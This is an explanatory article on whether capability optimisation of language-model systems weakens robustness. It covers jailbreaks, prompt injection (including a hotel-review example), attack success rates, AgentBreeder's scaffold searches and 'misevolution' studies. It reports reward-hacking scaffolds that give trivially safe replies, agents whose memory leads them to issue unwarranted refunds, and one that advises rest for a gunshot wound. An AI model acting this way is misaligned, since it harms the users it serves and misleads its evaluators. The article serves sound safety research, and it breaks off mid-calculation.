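# Does optimising language-model systems for capability weaken them against adversarial inputs?

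## What is optimised, what is attacked, and why the two might be linked

A language-model system is software built around a large language model, a neural network that reads text and produces more text. Developers improve these systems largely by search. They try many versions of the model, its instructions and the surrounding code, score each version on a set of tasks, and keep whatever scores best. Attackers also search, trying one wording after another until the system does something its developer or user does not want. Text written for that purpose is an *adversarial input*, and a system that withstands it is *robust*. Researchers disagree about whether the search for higher task scores makes systems less robust. Some test this by optimising a system for its task score alone and then attacking the result. Others improve attackers and defenders together, scoring each against the other,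 which is called co-evolution.

### The parts of a system

An assistant that manages someone's email and calendar has several parts. The central one is the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer gives it standing instructions in plain language. Tools, which are functions the model can call, let it search the inbox, create an event or send a message. Memory carries notes from one session into the next. Ordinary code around these parts controls when the model is called and what happens to its output. Some systems use several model calls to run a debate over an answer and then a vote on it. This code, together with its prompts, is the *scaffold*. The system's *configuration* is everything in it that a developer can vary.

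Developers optimise weights, text or code. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write the state of a system as (M, C, T, W). M is the model's weights, and C is the text that conditions the model, including instructions, memory and worked examples. T is the set of tools and W is the executable workflow, both of which are code. Mistakes in the weights are harder to undo than mistakes in text or tools. Training makes many small adjustments across the network, and Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can roll them back precisely. A developer can easily delete a bad sentence from a prompt. Tools are easy to delete too, but those that have proved useful tend to stay.

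Developers often optimise text and code with evolutionary search, which needs only a score for each candidate. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The search starts with a population of candidates and scores the *fitness* of each. It picks parents by fitness, alters or recombines them to make offspring, keeps the fittest of parents and offspring, and repeats. If fitness counts only solved tasks, ignoring a stranger's instruction does not in itself raise a candidate's score.

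### Attacks and how to count them

*Capability* here means measured performance on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment with 97 such tasks. In one, the user asks how many appointments there are on a given day. A system that gets more of these tasks right counts as more capable.

In a *jailbreak*, the user gets the model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might claim to be the teacher to get finished answers from a homework tutor trained not to give them. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user plants an adversarial instruction in material that the system reads. For example, a user might ask a travel assistant for the cheapest well-rated hotel in London, and a hotel review might contain an instruction to book the most expensive one in Paris. *Lessons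 from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this second attack an indirect prompt injection and classes jailbreaks as direct prompt injections.

The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If the planted review gets the Paris room booked in 8 runs out of 100, the ASR is 8%. A low ASR means little by itself, because an assistant that refuses to read any reviews would score 0% and be useless for choosing hotels. A companion measure, *benign utility*, therefore tracks the share of ordinary tasks that a defended system still completes when there is no attack.

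An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises to suit the defence in place. If a filter blocks every review containing the word "Paris", the attacker writes "the French capital". Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had optimised against Gemini 2.0 and replayed them on the later Gemini 2.5. The ASR was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, one method reached 94.6% in a scenario where the goal was to extract a passport number through a calendar tool. The two tests covered different scenarios, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% cannot be attributed to adapting alone. Adapting does not always help. In 24 pairings of a defence with an attack method on Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 and worse in 8, so a careful tester runs both.

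Attack success rates from different studies are rarely comparable. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition and calculated the success rate over all attempts by 464 contestants, including clumsy ones. In most scenarios, contestants also had to hide the attack from the user. The highest rate among 13 models was 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shi and colleagues instead report the success rate of the best attack text found after, typically, thousands of trial queries. Their figure of 94.6% and the competition's 8.5% can therefore both be right for closely related models.

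### Four ways in which capability could cost robustness

The most far-reaching possibility is a true trade-off, in which the two properties compete and past some point nobody can raise one without lowering the other. The idea is older than language models. Researchers on image classifiers found in the early 2010s that small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it. The standard remedy, adversarial training, changes the goal of training. In place of a low average error on ordinary pictures, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

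average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where x is a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the worst alteration that the rules allow. The weights that are best for this goal need not be best for ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that in some settings the conflict is inherent, while Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that accuracy and robustness could be reconciled.

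With language models, the debate is mostly about the reverse effect, the capability that a model loses when its developer trains it for safety, known as the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues and cites later findings that safety training can disturb the reasoning of models trained to reason at length. If that loss were unavoidable, optimising for capability would always favour giving up some safety, but at least part of it looks avoidable. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes some of the tax to fine-tuning on model answers, which adjusts the network for every word of a response, including the many that have no bearing on safety. Concentrating the updates on the safety-critical parts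 gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks and saw no noticeable drop on other tasks. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from the mixed evidence that researchers should measure safety and utility together rather than assume a loss.

A trade-off also applies only to systems on the *Pareto front*, the set of configurations that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A system short of the front can improve on both. Better training methods shrink the tax, which suggests that many current systems are short of the front.

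A more specific worry is that a model which is better at following its user's instructions will also be better at following an attacker's. The model receives the user's request and any outside text, such as the hotel review, as one stream, with no formal mark separating instructions from data. Shi and colleagues tested successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 and occasionally found that those which followed instructions better were easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same tendency among 2024 models, though partly because weak models accepted the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), by an independent researcher, offers weaker support. It reports tests of a handful of models over three weeks, in which configurations that were better at working out a disguised request were often readier to act on it. Schwarz notes counterexamples,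 and the data are a snapshot, so the result is more an illustration than evidence.

Capability can also come from connecting the model to more things. An assistant that can read email is more useful than one that can't, but anyone who has the user's address can send it instructions. Each connection can add places for an instruction to enter and actions for a successful attacker to trigger, even if the model itself is no easier to fool. Memory can also make an attack last longer. Lin and colleagues compare agents that stay fixed with agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or weights. Resetting a fixed agent clears the attack, but in a self-changing agent the attack can persist in whatever the agent carries forward. In Hermes, an open-source self-changing agent, all 40 of their test payloads persisted, and the built-in scanner blocked one. Those figures concern how long an attack lasts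 once inside, not how often attacks get in, and an agent with many tools might still have a low ASR at each of them.

The remaining mechanism, drift, needs no conflict between the two goals at all, only neglect. Dong and colleagues describe a self-changing system by a simple rule. Given a current state s and a proposed change u,

next state = Φ(s, u) if G(u; s) = 1, and s otherwise,

where Φ applies the change and G is the test for admitting it. When G checks only task scores, a change that happens to undo earlier safety training passes as easily as any other, and all later versions inherit it. Something similar happens in a single round of training. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, examined models that had undergone distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Here the aim was to pass on reasoning skill. For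 Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, the ASR under one attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on a standard set of harmful requests. That is their most dramatic case, and at least two other models became more resistant to the same attack. Across attacks, though, they found that distillation generally weakened safety, and they want developers to treat safety as an explicit objective at that stage.

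### The case for the opposite

A planted instruction often clearly conflicts with what the user asked for. If a user asks for a cheap room in London and the planted instruction is to book a suite in Paris, a model that understands the request well enough should notice the conflict. On this view, the understanding that makes a model more capable also helps it resist attacks.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) offers limited support. It gave 21 pretrained models tasks to learn from examples in the prompt, tampered with the prompt more and more strongly, and recorded the strongest tampering at which accuracy stayed above 70%. Models that scored below 70% on clean prompts tolerated almost no tampering. Above that threshold, tolerance tended to rise with model capacity, though there were exceptions, such as a model with 3 billion weights that slightly outdid one with 7 billion. But part of the result follows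 from the measure, since a model that starts below 70% cannot stay above it. Getting the right answer from corrupted examples also differs from refusing a stranger's order.

Li and colleagues tested 32 openly available models, and the three with the lowest attack success rates were all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But reasoning versions were generally more open to jailbreaks than their non-reasoning counterparts, so the top three results may reflect developers' safety work as much as the models' reasoning. Shi and colleagues take a middle position that fits these results fairly well. They report that Gemini's general abilities grew dramatically from early 2024 without a similar gain against prompt injection, and they expect little improvement in the short term unless developers deliberately get the model to reason about the problem. On this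 view, a model may need understanding to recognise an attack, but something in training or the prompt still has to make it consider who wrote an instruction.

### A worked example of selection

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much robustness a developer could lose by choosing on capability alone. The developer has 100 configurations and keeps the most capable one. Robustness is the percentage of attacks that a configuration resists, and its standard deviation across the 100 configurations is 10 percentage points. Capability and robustness each follow a bell curve, and r is the correlation between them.

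The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A configuration that stands z standard deviations above the mean in capability has an expected robustness r × z × 10 points away from the average. For the winner, therefore,

expected shift in robustness = r × 10 × 2.51 points.

The expected shift is about −7.5 points if the correlation is −0.3, and a gain of the same size if it is +0.3. If the correlation is zero, no shift is expected, no matter how strongly the developer selects.

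A single winner is weak evidence about r because the scatter around these averages is large. Even at r = −0.3, the winner is more robust than the average candidate in roughly one contest out of five. Enlarging the pool has a modest effect. The best of 1,000 candidates is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which raises the expected loss only from 7.5 to 9.7 points. Repeating the selection has a larger effect. If the developer makes 100 new variants of the winner, with the same spread and correlation, and chooses again, the expected loss grows by another 7.5 points.

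The formula compares the winner with the average of its own pool, and drift can lower that average. If random edits tend to damage safety training, the 100 variants are less robust on average than their parent configuration, and the winner is likely to be less robust than the parent even at a correlation of zero.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A capable model can still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Dziemian and colleagues single out Gemini 2.5 Pro as both highly capable and the most vulnerable of their 13 models, although they found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across all 13.

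Comparing finished products cannot show whether pressure for capability produces such systems by itself, because companies differ in how much safety training they do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, reports that more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall. It also reports that two OpenAI models of comparable capability, o3-mini and o4-mini, differed substantially in ASR, which capability cannot explain. The correlation in the worked example is within a single developer's pool of candidates. Estimating it requires optimising one configuration for capability and comparing the result with a run that differs only in what it rewards. AgentBreeder, an evolutionary search over scaffolds that can reward or penalise safety, comes close to this design.

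*Are new systems weaker than the ones they replaced?* Answering this requires using the same attack methods on the old and new versions, as Shi and colleagues did for Gemini. With their strongest method, the ASR fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5 in an email scenario, and from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario. Gemini 2.5, which its developer had trained on attacks, was both more capable than Gemini 2.0 and harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came last in the competition.

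## AgentBreeder: evolving agent scaffolds with safety rewarded or penalised

Rosser and Foerster (2025) ran AgentBreeder, an evolutionary search over scaffolds, with three different rewards. "Blue" mode favours scaffolds that are capable and safe, "red" mode favours scaffolds that are capable and unsafe, and a capability-only mode ignores safety. The model inside the scaffolds never changes, so any difference in safety comes from the code and prompts around it.

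AgentBreeder extends Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in 2024. In ADAS, a language model called the "meta agent" writes new scaffolds as Python programs, working from an archive of earlier programs and their scores. Because Python can express any computation, the meta agent can in principle write any scaffold. ADAS selects only for task performance. Rosser and Foerster added a safety score and a method, adapted from the older MAP-Elites algorithm, for keeping the population of scaffolds varied.

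### How a generation works

The search starts from the same seven hand-written scaffolds as ADAS. In the simplest, chain-of-thought, a single agent reasons step by step before it answers. Another samples several such answers and takes the most common one. The rest criticise and revise a draft, hold a debate, start from general principles, combine deliberately different answers, or give the question to an expert role. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answers the questions in all seven scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the meta agent. Each generation has five steps.

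1. The program runs each new scaffold on a sample of task questions and on 100 attack prompts, which gives a capability score and a safety score. Half of the task questions are ones that a chain-of-thought agent had answered correctly and half are ones it had got wrong, because small improvements are easier to detect on such a mixture.
2. An embedding model turns each scaffold's name and code into 12 numbers, so that similar programs get similar numbers. The program then groups neighbouring scaffolds into clusters. The number of clusters can change from one generation to the next.
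3. Within each cluster, the program finds the Pareto front. Only scaffolds on one of these fronts can become parents.
4. The program draws one parent for a mutation or two for a crossover, with mutation twice as likely. For a mutation, the meta agent receives the parent's code and a short instruction, such as to add a moderator or change the number of debate rounds. For a crossover, it receives two programs and combines them into a new one.
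5. The meta agent revises its program twice and gets up to three attempts at fixing errors.

The blue and capability-only runs lasted 20 generations of 10 new scaffolds each, so each run included 207 scaffolds, counting the seven seeds. The red run lasted 10 generations. The search never deletes a scaffold, and an old one can keep producing offspring until another in its cluster beats it.

Eighteen of the mutation instructions aim at capability. Another seven, used only in blue mode, aim at safety, for example by adding an agent that reviews the ethics of an answer, or a fail-safe that returns a default reply when it detects a harmful pattern. Blue mode therefore differs from capability-only mode in both what the meta agent writes and what the search rewards, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences.

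Evolved code does not always do what its labels suggest. Rosser and Foerster print in full one scaffold that makes 11 model calls. Experts in physics, biology and chemistry each analyse the question, a devil's advocate challenges each analysis, and each expert revises their answer. Another agent then combines the results, and a validator writes the final answer. But agents in this framework see only what the code posts to a shared discussion, and the code never posts the revised answers or the combined one. The validator therefore works from the first analyses and the challenges, and four of the 11 calls have no effect on the output. Selection on scores alone does not remove such steps. Because code may not do what its labels suggest, a mutation's effect on safety may also have little to do with its stated purpose.

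### Pareto selection on four invented scaffolds

One scaffold *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and only undominated scaffolds are on the Pareto front. Suppose that four scaffolds in the same cluster have these scores out of 100:

| Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Can be a parent in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | blue, red and capability-only mode |
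| B | 72 | 70 | blue mode |
| C | 68 | 55 | no mode |
| D | 60 | 20 | red mode |

In blue mode, B dominates C, and A dominates D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more capable and B is safer, so both can be parents. Red mode replaces safety with harm, which is 100 minus the safety score. A then has 80 for capability and 60 for harm, so it scores higher than B (72 and 30) and C (68 and 45) on both. D is the least capable but is also on the front because it is the most harmful. Capability-only mode keeps only A.

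The most capable scaffold in a cluster is on the front in every mode, regardless of how safe it is. Clustering also protects weaker candidates. If C's code were unusual enough to put it in its own cluster, it could be a parent in all three modes. Clustering therefore keeps the population varied but weakens selection for higher scores.

A Pareto front sets no minimum for safety. A developer could add one by rejecting every scaffold with a safety score below 50, which would remove A. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) similarly suggests that when an agent rewrites its own code, each version should pass safety tests before it writes the next.

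### What the safety score measures

The safety benchmark contains real attacks. It is the "attack-enhanced" part of SALAD-Bench, made up of harmful questions that its makers strengthened with known jailbreak methods. According to conference slides by Rosser and Foerster, it covers six kinds of attack, applied to prompts that had already drawn a harmful response from the base model. A language model judges each answer against yes-or-no questions that Rosser and Foerster derived from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The safety score is the percentage of answers that pass, so 100 minus that score is roughly an attack success rate.

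Nobody adapted the attacks to particular scaffolds. The final test uses prompts from the same collection that were not used in the search, so it shows whether a scaffold resists new examples of familiar attacks, but not how it would perform against a new method or an adaptive attacker. All the attacks are jailbreaks, so the results are not direct evidence about prompt injection.

The choice of prompts also hides one of the main ways a scaffold could weaken a model. If the base model gave in to every prompt in the set, testing on that set cannot reveal whether a scaffold makes the model comply with prompts that the base model would refuse.

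### Blue mode

Rosser and Foerster ran blue mode separately on three task benchmarks. DROP tests reading comprehension that involves counting and sorting, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. From each run they report the most capable scaffold, the safest, and one that balances capability and safety. The table gives the task score first and the safety score second. Each score comes from 250 test questions, and most have a 95% margin of error of 4 to 7 points.

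| Benchmark | Most capable seed | Most capable evolved scaffold | Balanced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 / 25.8 | 79.0 / 46.4 | 62.0 / 86.0 |
| MMLU | 81.6 / 25.8 | 85.2 / 54.0 | 84.0 / 84.4 |
| GPQA | 32.4 / 22.8 | 39.2 / 52.0 | 36.8 / 49.2 |

(On MMLU, a second seed also scored 81.6, with a safety score of 22.8.)

The headline result is an average safety improvement of 79.4% relative to the safest seed, which had a safety score of 40.8. The balanced choices exceeded that score by 45.2, 43.6 and 8.4 percentage points, or about 111%, 107% and 21%. The two large gains are far outside the margin of error, but the 8.4-point gain, on GPQA, is not clearly outside it.

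Rosser and Foerster also state that blue mode maintained or improved capability. That holds for the balanced choices on MMLU and GPQA. On DROP, the balanced choice scored 62.0 against 78.0 for the best seed, a loss too large to attribute to chance. Another scaffold from the DROP run scored 79.0, but its safety score was 46.4. Similarly, the reported 21% improvement on GPQA comes from the most capable scaffold of that run. Developers deploy one scaffold at a time, so they cannot combine the safety of one with the task score of another.

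Some scaffolds gave trivially safe replies to questions that called for a full answer. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without achieving what it is meant to measure. To detect it, Rosser and Foerster measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless questions that people often answer wrongly. The seeds scored between 85 and 87. The safest scaffold from the GPQA run scored 95.2 on safety but only 49.6 on helpfulness. The balanced choice from the MMLU run lost less helpfulness, scoring 76.0. TruthfulQA serves as a benign-utility test here, but a scaffold could pass it and still refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

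Even so, the most capable scaffold from each blue run was safer than the most capable seed, and its task score was at least as high. The seeds were therefore probably not on the Pareto front. Among the evolved scaffolds, however, there was a trade-off between safety and capability. On GPQA, the safest evolved scaffold had a higher safety score than the most capable one (95.2 versus 52.0) but a lower task score (31.2 versus 39.2).

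### Red mode

The abstract describes "adversarially weak scaffolds emerging concurrently with capability optimization" in red mode. Rosser and Foerster stress that nobody told the meta agent to write unsafe scaffolds. They present the run as simulating a developer who unknowingly exposes a model's weaknesses while trying to improve its task performance.

But red mode rewards scaffolds for being unsafe, which a developer unaware of the problem would not do. The run can show that capable, unsafe scaffolds exist and that a search can find them, but not that pressure for capability produces them, because testing that requires a search that scores scaffolds without regard to safety.

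The red run used DROP as its task. Its most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the attack prompts and scored 67.7 on the task. The chain-of-thought seed gave unsafe answers to 76.8% and scored 68.2. The unsafe-answer rates differ by 4.8 points, and each rate has a margin of error of 4.8 points. If the two measurements are independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The main result of red mode is therefore a scaffold about as capable and about as unsafe as the simplest seed.

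The most capable scaffold of the red run fits the claim even less well. It scored 75.0 on DROP, about the same as the best seed (74.9), but gave unsafe answers to only 26.0% of the attack prompts, compared with 46.4% to 76.8% for the seeds. Although the search rewarded harm, the task score of this comparatively safe scaffold was enough to keep it on the front, as with scaffold A in the invented example.

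One seed's safety scores raise a further doubt. Rosser and Foerster measured the seeds once for the blue experiments and again for the red one. For six of the seven seeds, the two safety measurements agree to within 8 points. The seventh, a scaffold that assigns expert roles, was safe on 18.0% of prompts in the first measurement and 53.6% in the second. It is unclear why the score of an unchanged scaffold moved by 36 points. If the first figure is right, this hand-written seed was already as unsafe as anything red mode evolved.

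Rosser and Foerster also measured the red run's progress as a *hypervolume*. With capability and harm each scored from 0 to 1, this is the area covering every pair of scores that at least one scaffold matches or beats. It rose from 0.573 for the seeds to 0.603 for the discovered scaffolds, an increase of about 5%.

AgentBreeder infers that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model than to strengthen it, because red mode beat every seed in half as many generations as blue mode used. The results give this little support. The seeds already gave unsafe answers to 65% of prompts on average, and red mode moved only 4.8 points past the least safe seed. Blue mode moved about 45 points past the safest seed on two of its three benchmarks. The hand-written multi-agent scaffolds did not all reduce safety either, since debate was safer than a single chain-of-thought agent in both measurements.

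### The capability-only run

Capability-only mode comes closest to testing whether optimising for capability weakens a system. Rosser and Foerster ran it for 20 generations on each of the three benchmarks and tested the winners on 500 questions. They also tested three seeds and the best scaffolds from ADAS, which had likewise selected for capability alone. Every test used GPT-4o mini. The table again gives the task score first and the safety score second.

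| Benchmark | Most capable seed | Capability-only winner | ADAS winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 70.4 / 31.2 | 72.3 / 39.4 | 72.0 / 57.0 |
| MMLU | 82.6 / 17.8 | 82.4 / 58.0 | 80.4 / 76.4 |
| GPQA | 39.4 / 55.6 | 41.2 / 43.8 | 37.4 / 61.0 |

Selection for capability did not consistently reduce safety. AgentBreeder's winner was safer than the most capable seed on DROP and MMLU and less safe on GPQA, and the differences on MMLU and GPQA are larger than the margins of error. All three ADAS winners had higher safety scores than the corresponding seeds, though the difference on GPQA is small. Rosser and Foerster conclude that leaving safety out of the objective does not strongly raise or lower it.

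This is the fairest reading of the data, but the search hardly raised capability, so the test is weak evidence about whether larger gains would reduce safety. Task scores changed by +1.9, −0.2 and +1.8 points relative to the best seed, all within the margin of error. Rosser and Foerster suggest three reasons why scaffolds add less to newer models: the models may have memorised some benchmark answers, their higher starting scores make small gains harder to distinguish from noise, and their training already includes the detailed reasoning that older scaffolds had to prompt for.

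The seven seeds give a rough estimate of r, the correlation between capability and robustness in the earlier worked example. Calculated from the published DROP and safety scores, r is −0.09 in the first set of measurements and +0.04 in the second. Both are close to zero, but with only seven scaffolds the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.8 and +0.7. The estimate also comes from designs that people chose, whereas r in the worked example describes the variants that a search generates.

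Chance differences between runs look large too. On DROP, the most capable scaffold from the red run, which penalised safety, was safe on 74.0% of attack prompts, compared with 39.4% for the most capable scaffold from the capability-only run. Neither reward explains why the red run's scaffold was safer, and one run of each is too few to show how much a repeat would differ. Repeats would not be expensive, since all three capability-only runs together cost about $400 and ten repetitions would cost about $4,000.

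The design also does not test whether a search for capability would remove existing safeguards. A search over scaffolds cannot undo the safety training in the model's weights, and the seeds are general reasoning patterns with no evident safeguards to remove. Working systems often have safeguards in their scaffolds. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), on agents that edit their own scaffolds, lists the removal of safety restrictions as a risk and keeps all of its safeguards in parts that the agent cannot modify. Capability-only AgentBreeder could have tested this risk if the seeds had included a working filter that slightly reduced task performance.

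Rosser and Foerster also conclude from the comparison that searching for capability and safety together finds more capable scaffolds than searching for capability alone. They attribute this to the second benchmark giving the search a clearer signal about which candidates are good. Blue mode did show larger gains over its seeds on MMLU and GPQA. But these results leave the question open, because the two experiments scored the seeds differently and the capability-only winner had the higher final score on GPQA, 41.2 against 39.2.

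### Red and blue never compete

AgentBreeder's red mode evolves systems that are easy to attack, using the same kind of fixed prompts as blue mode. It does not evolve attackers or attack prompts, and the red and blue populations evolve in separate runs and never interact. This differs from the security exercises that the names come from, in which one team attacks and the other defends.

The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines co-evolution as change over time in at least two units, each of which puts pressure on how the other changes. In AgentBreeder the scaffolds change but the attacks do not, so all three modes are one-sided optimisation. For attacks and scaffolds to co-evolve, the search would also need to evolve a population of attack prompts, scoring them by their success against the current scaffolds and revising them as those scaffolds improved.

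Because there is no contest, blue mode's best scores are limited evidence of safety. A safety score of 86.0 shows that a scaffold withstands most of a fixed set of attacks, but newly developed attacks might still succeed, a limitation shared by the test that replayed old attacks on Gemini 2.5. Red mode is still useful for testing before release. A company that sells access to a model cannot foresee every scaffold its customers will build, and a search for unsafe ones might reveal which designs expose the model's weaknesses.

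### The authors' limitations and a later search

Rosser and Foerster call the work a proof of concept. They acknowledge that cost kept the runs short and the populations small, and that the gains in task performance were marginal. They also acknowledge that a few benchmarks cannot cover all real capabilities and safety problems. Starting from only seven seeds may also have limited the variety of scaffolds. They scored each scaffold by its final answers without tracing which agent or exchange made an attack succeed, and they suggest that future work follow the interactions between agents and tools.

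*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a later method that cites AgentBreeder, also uses a Pareto search and tests it on agents that use tools. It searches over less than AgentBreeder does, keeping the model, tools and code fixed and evolving only a short written policy for how the agent should plan, use its tools, check its work and stop. The search starts afresh for every user request and makes seven complete attempts at it, a first attempt followed by two generations of three. Each generation has one new policy aimed at task performance, one at the quality of the intermediate steps and one at safety.

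For TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests, the table gives the reported task and risk scores, in that order. Higher task scores and lower risk scores are better. The risk score rises when untrusted text from a tool influences the agent's actions or answer.

| Model | Unoptimised agent | Best attempt on the task | Safest attempt | Balanced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.493 / 0.533 | 0.668 / 0.499 | 0.497 / 0.129 | 0.585 / 0.400 |
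| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.748 / 0.304 | 0.871 / 0.247 | 0.650 / 0.063 | 0.844 / 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.631 / 0.275 | 0.750 / 0.263 | 0.538 / 0.022 | 0.726 / 0.179 |

The pattern resembles the one in blue mode. Compared with the unoptimised agent, the balanced choice improved on both measures for all three models, and even the best attempt on the task was slightly less risky. Within the pool of attempts, though, there was a trade-off, since choosing the safest attempt over the best one on the task lowered the task score by 0.17 to 0.22.

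These results do not replace a capability-only run, because the pool included policies written to improve safety. One comparison method did select parents and offspring on task score alone. The resulting agent had a lower risk than the unoptimised agent on two models and a slightly higher risk on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Jiang and colleagues applied a safety filter before choosing which attempt to report, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of optimising for capability either.

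They also tested prompt injection on AgentDojo. With Qwen3, the attack success rate fell from 9.4% to zero over 64 cases, while the share of user tasks completed rose from 45% to 58%. Running the original agent seven times and choosing the best attempt only lowered the attack success rate to 7.8%, so the evolved policies contributed something beyond extra attempts. With only 64 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The search also gets feedback on how each attack affected earlier attempts before it chooses which attempt to return. To use this method in practice, a developer would need an evaluator that could recognise such an attack and somewhere safe to run the attempts, because in a live inbox a discarded attempt could already have sent an email.

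## Agents that improve themselves with no attacker present

AgentBreeder's capability-only search varied only the scaffold and hardly raised task scores. Self-improving agents can change more than their scaffold. After each task, they use feedback on their performance to update their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied all four kinds of update in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, mostly using methods that other groups had designed to improve task performance. They call it *misevolution* when an agent's own updates lead to harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

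### Safety before and after

The table gives some of their results. SEAgent, which operates desktop software, and SE-Agent, which fixes code, are unrelated systems.

| What changes | Agent and starting model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-14B-Base | Harmful questions answered safely | 78.2% | 70.8% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Malware requests clearly refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
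| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Risky computer tasks completed unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware requests clearly refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malware requests clearly refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

All five moved in the unsafe direction. Shao and colleagues list no task scores alongside these figures, so the table cannot show how much safety each agent lost for a given gain in capability. Their experiments on tools have no "before" measurement.

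Absolute Zero updates a model's weights by having the model set itself coding problems and solve them. The model earns rewards for setting problems of a useful difficulty and for solving them correctly, and neither reward depends on safety. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models on three sets of harmful questions before and after this training. The share of safe answers fell in all 12 comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. The most precise results come from SALAD-Bench, where the share fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points on more than 21,000 questions. These were plain questions, whereas AgentBreeder used jailbreak versions. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

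They hypothesise that safety training is shallow, so further training can wear it away even if the new data contain nothing harmful. This fits some of their own cases poorly. The two "Base" models also declined, although developers release Base models before most of the safety training. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one of them from 59.5% to 62.75% safe answers, still below its original 64.0%.

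SE-Agent improves by adding to its memory while its weights stay fixed. It worked through 50 software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then put these notes into the prompt and asked for malware. Clear refusals fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of requests that produced working malicious code, by the benchmark's standard, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A likely reason is that the notes contain only examples of completing the task, because refusing never counts as a success on a software problem.

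A second experiment shows more directly how remembered successes can outweigh caution. Shao and colleagues wrote memories by hand for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The medical agent's memory recorded that reassuring patients had earned a high satisfaction score 99% of the time, and sending them to an emergency room 1% of the time. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and steady breathing, citing those two percentages as its reason. In a similar test, Claude 4 Sonnet told the user to call an ambulance despite identifying the same poor record for emergency referrals. Across seven models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when the memory was empty.

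Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if the agent itself decides what to change. The experiment with hand-written memories doesn't meet that definition. It shows how models respond to a skewed memory, but not how often agents acquire one. Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until about the 60th conversation, when it began giving refunds regardless of the request. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This result comes from a single run, and each safety score is based on 10 test queries.

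An agent may write a tool that is safe for one task and later reuse it on a task where it is unsafe. One agent wrote a function that removed personal details from customer records by looking for names and phone numbers. It then used the function on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient. In 25 pairs of tasks built around common security flaws, agents produced unsafe results on 56% to 76% of the second tasks, depending on the model. These rates do not show that reusing tools caused the problem, because an agent that wrote fresh code for every task might do no better.

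AFlow, like AgentBreeder, searches over workflows, which are programs that call a model. The search started from a single call and ran for 20 rounds to find the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The highest-scoring workflow generated three answers and used the model to pick the best. On malware requests, this selection step tended to favour the most complete answer, which could also be the most harmful. In one case, two drafts only simulated contacting an attacker's server, and the model chose the third, which actually contacted it.

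A rough calculation shows how much this step alone could matter. Suppose that each draft is a refusal with probability 0.363, the rate before optimisation, that the three drafts are independent, and that the selector always prefers code to a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three drafts do:

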